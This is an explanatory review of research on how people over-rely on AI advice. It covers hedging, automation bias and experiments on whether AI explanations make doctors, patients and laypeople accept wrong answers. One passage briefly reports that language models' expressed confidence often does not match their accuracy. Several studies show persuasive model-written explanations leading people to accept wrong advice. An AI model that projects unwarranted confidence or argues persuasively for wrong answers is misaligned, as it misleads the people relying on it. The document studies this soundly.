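When the AI's answer was wrong, people accepted it 67% of the time if the AI didn't hedge and 52% if it hedged in the first person. Without an AI, 35% reached the same wrong answer. Only first-person hedging improved overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The analysis that separated right from wrong AI answers was exploratory.

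The AI's answers also made people less likely to search the internet themselves. About 93% of the group without AI reported doing so, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedging. In the first-person group, people searched more often when an answer contained a hedge (34%) than when it didn't (23%).

Hedging makes people less accurate when the AI's advice is right. Within the first-person group, a hedge on a right answer lowered participants' accuracy from about 92% to 89%, while a hedge on a wrong answer raised it from 43.6% to 52.0%. General hedging had larger effects in both directions, lowering accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raising it from 32.8% to 48.0% when it was wrong.

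Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be its accuracy, L the accuracy that people lose when it hedges a right answer and G the accuracy they gain when it hedges a wrong one. Hedging every answer then improves average accuracy only if

(1 − p)·G > p·L

Figures from Kim and colleagues imply that first-person hedging on every answer would help only if the AI were right less than roughly 70% of the time, and general hedging only below about 57%. If accepting a wrong answer were five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, these limits would rise to roughly 92% and 87%. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate AI. It suggests that a highly accurate system should hedge only on the answers most likely to be wrong.

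An explanation's wording needs to reflect the real chance of error. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' expressions of confidence and doubt did not reliably match their accuracy. Training that rewards confident answers may partly explain this. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) compared how models express confidence, using human-annotated answers that ranged from highly confident to a refusal to reply.

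Hedging can also put users off. People who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedging. Most people who saw hedges thought the system had trouble answering the question, which is a reason to check the answer. But a few thought its makers wanted to avoid liability or make it seem thoughtful, and someone who sees a hedge as a legal formality has little reason to treat it as a warning.

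### Complacency and the belief in perfect machines

Complacency means paying too little attention to a machine because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. For example, a nurse preparing drugs may glance less often at a heart monitor that has always sounded the alarm in time. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, which affects both individuals and teams.

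Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both problems. If they are right, people may accept wrong advice without weighing contrary evidence that is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and its designers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

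People may also overestimate machines from the start. In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues published three experiments in which nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with help from automated aids or other people. Later researchers credit this work with describing a "perfect automation schema", the belief that automated systems perform perfectly. Users can expect an aid to outperform them even after being told it makes mistakes. Once they see an obvious error, they may lose so much trust that they reject good advice.

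An AI's reputation therefore depends on which errors people notice. An AI that mistakes churros for sweet potato fries, as in the meal experiment, would soon lose its good reputation. But if a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis because the explanation is plausible, and never learns the outcome, the case will seem like another success. A convincing explanation could make the AI's record look better than it is, which would make the next explanation more convincing.

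Even frequent errors can go unnoticed when nobody adds them up. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge how a model performs across a population.

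Belief in perfect machines can't fully explain overreliance. The same review describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians identical wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

Suppose an AI is wrong in one case in 500, and a radiographer reviews 20 of its results a day. An error would come up about once every 25 working days. About 37% of radiographers in this position would see no errors in their first 500 cases (0.998 to the power of 500), which is five weeks of work.

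Checking is also poorly rewarded. If the AI is wrong in one case in 500 and a proper check takes two minutes, the radiographer will spend nearly 17 hours on checks for every error that comes up. If the checks reveal only 60% of errors, each one caught will take about 28 hours. The radiographer gets almost no practice at spotting errors, and skipping a check nearly always turns out fine. With an AI that is wrong in one case in five, an error would come up after ten minutes of checking on average, so the radiographer would soon learn what the AI's mistakes look like and would have a reason to keep looking for them.

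Users can learn little about a good system's accuracy from a short run of successes. An AI that is right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of getting its first ten cases right. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes five times as many errors but still has a 60% chance.

Better accuracy can make patients safer overall, even though it makes each remaining error harder to catch. If an AI were wrong once in 500 cases and the radiographer accepted every error, they would accept two errors per 1,000 patients. If it were wrong once in five cases and they accepted only a fifth of its errors, they would accept 40.

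Experiments can't easily reproduce the low error rates of real systems. If an AI made one error in every 500 cases, a participant who reviewed 40 cases would probably see none, so researchers make the AI wrong far more often than a real system would be. Participants then have more chances to become suspicious than people do at work, and may accept a smaller share of the errors.

### Wrong advice from a system that seems reliable

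Dratsch and colleagues (2023), Qazi and colleagues (2025) and Vinas and colleagues (2026) all gave doctors wrong AI advice. None compared the same advice with and without an explanation, so their results show how strongly wrong advice can influence doctors but not how much an explanation adds to that influence.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct so that the system would seem credible, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

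| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong category in more than half of cases.

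The AI's early run of correct suggestions misled the radiologists about its accuracy. An AI that is wrong in 30% of cases, as this one was later, has only about a 3% chance of getting its first ten cases right. So it was reasonable to trust the system at that point, although the radiologists could still have rejected its mistakes by looking at the images.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers and 20 brain scans, found that false AI findings did not sway very experienced readers. Of the scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI but 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to establish how much protection experience gives.

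Wrong AI advice can leave doctors more confident than before. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with 50 general practitioners, incorrect AI information about skin lesions lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, yet the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

Training doesn't reliably prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three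 of the six cases.

About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose recommendations had no inserted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations had errors inserted in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points across all six cases, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without inserted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

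People don't always reject advice they find doubtful. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 fictional cases with recommendations written by a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong, and participants learned after each case whether the AI had been right. They trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 50% of them. They also rejected 16% of the right ones.

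### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors may also stick with an AI's judgement when treatment results show it is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 223 physicians to treat patients with a fictitious disease. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

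In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others, so many patients went without a drug that would have helped them. When asked afterwards to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, physicians gave it 69.5 for the highly sensitive group and 51 for the other, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

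The physicians' choices helped make the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the highly sensitive group would recover and 48% of the other group, only because more of the first group received the drug. Treated patients recovered equally often in both groups, so a physician had to compare treated patients alone to discover the mistake.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of the highly sensitive group and 37% of the other, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. Most recoveries in the highly sensitive group followed treatment, which may have made the drug seem to work. To see that it didn't, physicians had to take into account the patients who recovered without it.

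In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI more reliable, or who felt more positive about AI in general, were no more influenced by the labels than other physicians. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users. But neither experiment had a group without labels, or one that believed the labels came from a person, so the results don't show that the AI's involvement made the labels more persuasive.

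The physicians also had unusually little information with which to challenge the AI. They knew only what they saw of the disease during the task, and had no medical history or test results. Vinas and colleagues accept that some deference may have been reasonable, since doctors normally work with classifications that others have already tested. Nobody told the physicians how accurate this one was, and they may have assumed it had been validated. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which used the same fictitious disease, students who were warned that the AI could be wrong were less likely to adopt its bias.

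## Do explanations make people accept wrong advice more often than advice alone?

In most experiments that compare the same AI advice with and without an explanation, people agree with the advice more often when it comes with an explanation. They usually accept more wrong advice too, although few experiments include enough AI errors to measure how much more. Most participants were members of the public judging things like product reviews or used-car prices, because researchers can recruit hundreds of people for such tasks without putting anyone at risk. Professionals might react differently when a life depends on the answer.

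### How extra agreement can look like better judgement

An explanation might make people more willing to accept whatever an AI recommends without helping them spot its mistakes. Suppose it raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount, d. In a yes/no task where the AI's accuracy is p, people's accuracy then changes by

p·d − (1 − p)·d = (2p − 1)·d

If the AI is right 75% of the time, 10 points of extra agreement raise accuracy by 5 points. People would seem to be judging the advice better when they were only agreeing with it more often.

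In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed a related weakness in eight earlier studies of AI explanations. In all eight, the AI would apparently have done better alone than the people it advised. In one, people identifying fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time without help and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Another was the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where the AI was right 75% of the time, so copying it would have worked about as well as reading its explanations.

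### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues instead chose tasks in which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. Some of the 1,626 online workers they recruited judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or negative, and others answered questions from the Law School Admission Test, a US exam that includes logical reasoning. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions. Participants earned more for accurate answers.

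For each task, about 100 people worked alone, about 100 saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and other groups of about 100 also saw an explanation. On the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. On the exam questions, it was a short written argument for the AI's answer. A researcher condensed the arguments for right answers from a test-preparation book and wrote the ones for wrong answers in the same style, so that they read equally well.

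People working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw an explanation scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and the exam questions, however, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a one-point rise in acceptance of right advice offsets a 5.25-point rise in acceptance of wrong advice in overall accuracy (0.84 ÷ 0.16 = 5.25).

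Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided and so learned to discount the AI, and participants did report ignoring it more often on this task. But everyone doing a task saw the same AI mistakes, only eight in each set of 50 reviews and seven on the 20 exam questions, so a few unusual items could explain the difference between tasks.

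Everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence score, which already hinted at when to be careful. The experiment shows that explanations added little when people had that score, but it can't show how an answer with an explanation compares with an answer alone.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was less confident than usual. People agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. In each set of reviews, 25 had highlights for both answers, and the AI was right on 18 of them, so many of the additional answers people rejected may have been right. Still, when a researcher chose the highlights by hand, 70% of people judging beer reviews found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

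### Averages across many experiments

In 2022, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments on whether explanations improve the decisions people make with AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that they found AI help improved people's performance, but explanations had no effect beyond that of the AI's answer. It also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. That result concerns AI assistance in general rather than explanations.

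These averages don't settle whether explanations cause overreliance, because gains on right advice can cancel out losses on wrong advice.

Explanations can also fail to correct underreliance. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have done much better by always following it. Their confidence rose over the three stages even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

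### Text written to persuade

Schemmer and colleagues pooled research mainly on explanations based on rules or feature weights. Language models can instead write arguments, and can make them more or less forceful on request. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether more forceful explanations change people's decisions.

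The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predict from short profiles whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Each of the 320 participants made 20 decisions about students or about incomes, and learned after each one whether they had been right. A quarter of them saw only the profile and the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations were similar in length and reading difficulty. The model's accuracy was about 67% to 69% for students and 72% to 76% for incomes.

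Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral explanations. Reliance tapered off with the most persuasive text, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that reliance would keep rising with persuasiveness.

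People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In an exploratory analysis, explanations weakened this pattern because they increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This makes the unchanged accuracy unsurprising. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people agree with its right and wrong advice five percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by only two points, which is hard to detect with 80 people per group.

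People who read strongly persuasive explanations also took much longer to decide, even though timing started only once the whole explanation was on the screen. In the two persuasive groups, 18 and 19 people out of 80 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 24 with no explanation and 25 with a neutral one, but these differences could be due to chance.

### Screening real proposals

In a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social projects, 72 experts and 156 other screeners decided which of 48 proposals for a global health competition should go to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, and the recommendation with written reasons for it.

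The researchers changed their account of the results as they revised the paper. The 2024 version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, focused on how often screeners followed the AI. Written reasons made no difference when the AI recommended rejection on factual criteria. On criteria that required personal judgement, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

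Lane, Boussioux and colleagues were also emphasising decision quality by the time they published *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025). Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those without it. Screeners who saw only the recommendation and those who also saw written reasons both made better decisions than unaided screeners, but the written reasons produced no further improvement.

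*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the 2026 version is less favourable to explanations. In that version, recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners who read the reasons were particularly likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, so they turned down more proposals that a panel of experts would have advanced.

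The versions therefore differ on whether explained advice was better than no AI. In the later two, compared with a bare recommendation, written reasons made screeners more likely to follow the advice but did not lead to better decisions. The expert panel's opinion is also an imperfect standard, because nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the latest version by the technology company Okoone, gives rates of agreement with the AI of 54% for unaided screeners and roughly 75% for both AI groups. If those figures are right, the harm came mainly from which recommendations people followed, and a manager who monitored only the overall agreement rate would have missed it.

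The 2024 version also offers tentative evidence that closer reading can help. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual grounds for rejection overruled it more often, especially when the AI gave written reasons. But they may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

### Bad explanations for right advice

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues use the term "white box paradox" for cases in which a plausible explanation persuades someone to follow wrong advice. The name refers to the common description of AI as a "black box" whose workings nobody can see. Their 2024 experiment tested the opposite danger, that a misleading explanation might lead people to reject right advice.

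In one study, 22 master's students received 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen answers were right, but six of those came with misleading explanations. For example, one puzzle asked which item didn't belong in a list. The AI correctly ruled out "flowers", but said this was because the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

Students were significantly less accurate when the AI's right answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one. The effect was larger among students who did worse on the puzzles overall. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so students may not have noticed anything wrong with the misleading ones. But the two kinds accompanied different puzzles, and some of the gap in accuracy could reflect the puzzles' difficulty. Because no group saw the answers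 without explanations, the experiment can't show whether explanations did more harm than good overall.

An explanation can also make people more sceptical without making them better at choosing which advice to reject. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI read biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule it when the explanation highlighted gendered words such as "he" and "she" than when it highlighted relevant words such as "research". They suspected gender bias, but these decisions to overrule it were no more accurate than the others.

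### Better decisions without better discrimination

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is more favorable to explanations. The researchers recruited 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but excluded professional dealers and appraisers. Each participant judged whether the asking price in each of 16 German listings was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had set the correct answers. Advice from GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, was right in 12 of the 16 cases.

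Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, and some saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone.

| What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
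| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

With the groups combined, explanations increased acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant improvement. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not significant. The researchers do not conclude that explanations helped people recognise good advice and did no harm when the advice was bad, because two effects may not reliably differ even when one is significant and the other is not.

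With explanations, acceptance of right advice rose by 4.7 percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by 2.3 (from 60.0% to 62.3%). A test comparing the two increases showed no sign of a real difference, so the experiment did not show that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong. The experiment was much better at detecting changes in acceptance of right advice, because each participant saw 12 pieces of right advice and only four of wrong advice.

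A greater tendency to accept advice, whether right or wrong, can account for most of the improvement in accuracy. The two changes imply a gain of about 2.9 points (0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3). If acceptance of wrong advice had risen by 4.7 points, as acceptance of correct advice did, accuracy would still have improved by about 2.4 points, roughly four-fifths as much.

The experiment also can't rule out harm, because it included few AI errors. The effect on how often people rejected wrong advice could plausibly be anything from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* compares this result with earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, who found that feature weights led people to accept right advice more often without making them reject wrong advice less often.

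Showing people the separate verdicts did more harm, significantly reducing the rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% across the groups. The effect came entirely from listings where the two verdicts agreed. For those, people rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice when they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't. Agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

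In a safety-critical setting, the group that makes the most correct decisions might not be the best one. Compared with people who saw only the overall verdict, those who saw all the verdicts and explanations rejected right advice in 7.2 fewer cases per 100, but accepted wrong advice in two more. The fuller display would do net harm if accepting wrong advice were more than 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That threshold is very uncertain because each person encountered so few AI errors.

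### Explanations that add information

Explanations seldom help people tell right advice from wrong, perhaps partly because they often contain little that people can't already see. In the used-car experiment, the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) examines this possibility by reanalysing earlier experiments on judging whether texts were positive or negative and on detecting deceptive texts.

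For positive and negative texts, the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people had already considered, so the researchers were not surprised that they made little difference. For deceptive texts, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. People have more to gain from help with this task, since participants working alone did barely better than chance in the fake-review studies listed by Bansal and colleagues. The reanalysis suggests that explanations could increase accuracy by roughly 10% on one task and 15% on the other if they helped people use all the information in the text.

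*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants became more accurate when explanations complemented their private information. Participants still undervalued the explanations, which suggests that people may be as poor at recognising useful explanations as they are at resisting merely persuasive ones.

These successes are compatible with the less encouraging results, because an explanation can help only if it gives people information about whether the advice is right. An organisation that adds explanations to an AI's advice should expect its staff to agree with the AI more often, but it has little reason to expect them to get better at telling right advice from wrong unless the explanations supply evidence they lacked or make the advice easier to check.

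## What happens when doctors and patients read explained advice that is wrong?

Doctors and patients often follow wrong advice that an AI has explained, but how often depends on the kind of explanation and on whether they can check it. In one experiment, text explanations led doctors and medical students to accept more wrong X-ray findings than saliency maps did. In another, on skin cancer, they made members of the public follow the AI more closely, whether it was right or wrong. But physicians in the skin cancer experiment seemed to resist wrong advice, and radiologists in a third experiment did best with step-by-step explanations. The results differ partly because the researchers measured harm in different ways.

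### X-ray findings with good and bad explanations

The 85 doctors and medical students in the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues had training in reading chest X-rays, but most were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's finding, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a text explanation and 20 with both. They also read some background on the patient, then said whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. They believed they were using four AI models, but the same one made every prediction. As an incentive, the top fifth of performers earned double pay.

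Kayser and colleagues used the radiologists' ratings to split the explanations into a more correct and a less correct half, which gave four pairings with right and wrong advice:

- **Revealing:** the advice is wrong and the explanation is poor. When the AI wrongly reported atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.
- **Misleading:** the advice is wrong but the explanation is good, as with the false finding of alveolar haemorrhage.
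- **Confusing:** the advice is right but the explanation is poor, as with the correct finding of aspiration.
- **Convincing:** the advice is right and the explanation is good. When the AI correctly reported pneumonia, participants did well, especially with text.

People can use the quality of an explanation to judge whether the advice is right. This helps when the explanation is revealing or convincing, but leads them toward the wrong judgment when it is misleading or confusing.

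Participants made little use of this clue when they read text explanations, because they tended to agree with the AI even when the explanation was poor. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, they were 6.6 percentage points more accurate with text than with a saliency map. When the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with text and a map together. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

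The losses of 6.2 and 7.3 points compare text with other explanations, not with the finding alone. Kayser and colleagues did not report a significant difference between text and the finding alone across all the wrong advice. The clearest evidence that text was worse than no explanation comes from the misleading pairing, where participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong finding if they read a text explanation than if they saw the finding alone.

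These effects cancelled out on average because the AI was right 70% of the time. At that rate, a gain of 2.7 points on right advice offsets a loss of 6.2 points on wrong advice.

When the explanation's quality matched that of the advice, as in the revealing and convincing pairings, participants who saw both text and a saliency map were 6.3 points more accurate than with the finding alone, 7.1 points more accurate than with text and 4.5 points more accurate than with a map. Seeing both may help because readers can compare them and notice a problem if, for example, the text describes the lower right lung but the map highlights the collarbone. When the explanation's quality didn't match the advice, maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and the combination probably did some harm too.

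Participants still liked text best. They gave it an average rank of 1.85 out of four, compared with 2.05 for text with a map, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for a map alone. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Rushing does not explain why they accepted the text, because they spent longer on each X-ray with text (42.8 seconds) than with the finding alone (36.0 seconds).

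### Melanomas and harmless moles

Patients have far less medical knowledge to check an explanation against than doctors do. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public, as well as physicians and medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The members of the public first learned the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw an AI's predictions, which were right for ten photographs and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's confidence score alone, a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text explanation.

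One model made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4V the first model's diagnosis, even when it was wrong, and asked for reasons in short bullet points. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made the explanations sound more confident.

GPT-4V sometimes cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see, but it rarely invented them. When it mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, it cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and participants had just learned to look for it.

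The table shows how much each kind of advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text made both the gain and the loss about one and a half times as large as they were with the bare prediction. This is what would happen if text made people follow the AI more without helping them judge when it was right. Text had the best average result because the AI was right in 10 of the 12 cases.

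Per 100 cases, text explanations led people to reject about four fewer right answers and accept about one more wrong answer than the prediction alone did. On these figures, the explanations would do net harm if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 3.7 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The real threshold also depends on the type of error, since telling someone that a melanoma is harmless is much more dangerous than telling them that a harmless spot is a melanoma.

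The evidence that text increased deference is stronger than the evidence that it improved results when the AI was right or worsened them when it was wrong. Text significantly widened the gap between people's results in those two cases, but neither effect alone was statistically significant compared with the bare prediction. The harm is especially hard to measure because each person saw only two wrong predictions.

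Average accuracy improved mostly because the AI helped people avoid false alarms. There was no clear sign that it helped them find cancers. With AI advice of any kind, people's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the gain on melanomas could easily be due to chance.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poor text explanations helped people more than poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images, which suggests that readers didn't notice or didn't mind the poor quality. When the AI was wrong, people did 12 points worse with a good text explanation than with a good heat map, but there was no clear difference when the explanations were poor. Kayser and colleagues also found text most harmful when a good explanation supported a wrong finding. But the 12-point gap comes from one of eight such comparisons,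 so it could be due to chance.

Text also weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. In the clinic, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, the doctor has to find the right diagnosis and also talk the patient out of a wrong one.

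### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years of experience. Each physician looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, most likely first. The researchers focused on four diseases, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, but mixed them with 30 others. They expected the AI to be right in about 79% of cases.

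Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. AI help raised this by 21.5 points, to about 33%. The prediction alone raised it most, by 25.8 points, and a text explanation raised it least, by 17.7, though this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation, and Zewe reports that the incorrect help did not mislead them.

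That conclusion is too strong, because the physicians had few correct answers to abandon. Suppose wrong advice makes people abandon 60% of the answers they would have got right. Members of the public, who started at about 70% accuracy, would lose 42 percentage points, while physicians, who started at 11.5%, would lose only 7. The physicians would look six times as resistant even though the advice was equally persuasive in both groups.

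A loss of 7 points would also be hard to detect. About 38 physicians saw each kind of explanation, and each saw two or three wrong predictions. If those cases were as difficult as the others, physicians would have known the right answer in only about 11 of them for each kind of explanation.

Measuring accuracy also misses some overreliance entirely. A physician might think a rash is psoriasis, then change the diagnosis to eczema after reading an AI's explanation for eczema. If the patient has Lyme disease, the physician was wrong both before and after, so accuracy stays the same. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

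The physicians may also have been reluctant to change their minds in general. The AI was right in about 80% of the cases involving the four main diseases, but physicians put the right diagnosis first in only about 33%, so they ranked the AI's right answer first in at most about two-fifths of the cases where it had one. They were more willing to include it lower down, since the right diagnosis was among their three answers in about 60% of cases. Someone who usually keeps their first answer will resist a lot of wrong advice without noticing that it is wrong.

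Text did help physicians in one clear way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. Physicians who know when they are unsure can order a test or refer the patient, although the experiment didn't measure whether they would.

### Comparing physicians with students

Because the public and the physicians did different tasks, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which is a better test of whether expertise protects people. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they answered incorrectly in every case where the AI was wrong. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

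But under this measure, a lack of knowledge can look like deference. If the AI was wrong on only two cases, a physician who ignored it and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would get both wrong 78% of the time (0.885 squared), and the researchers would then classify that physician as deferential. A member of the public with 70% accuracy would get both wrong only 9% of the time. Physicians may therefore have seemed less deferential than students partly because they knew more, even if the AI's advice influenced both groups equally.

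The same problem affects the finding that deferential people did worse without AI. Among the public, their unaided accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. People who are bad at a task probably do rely more on help, but the definition of deference would produce some of this difference even if they didn't.

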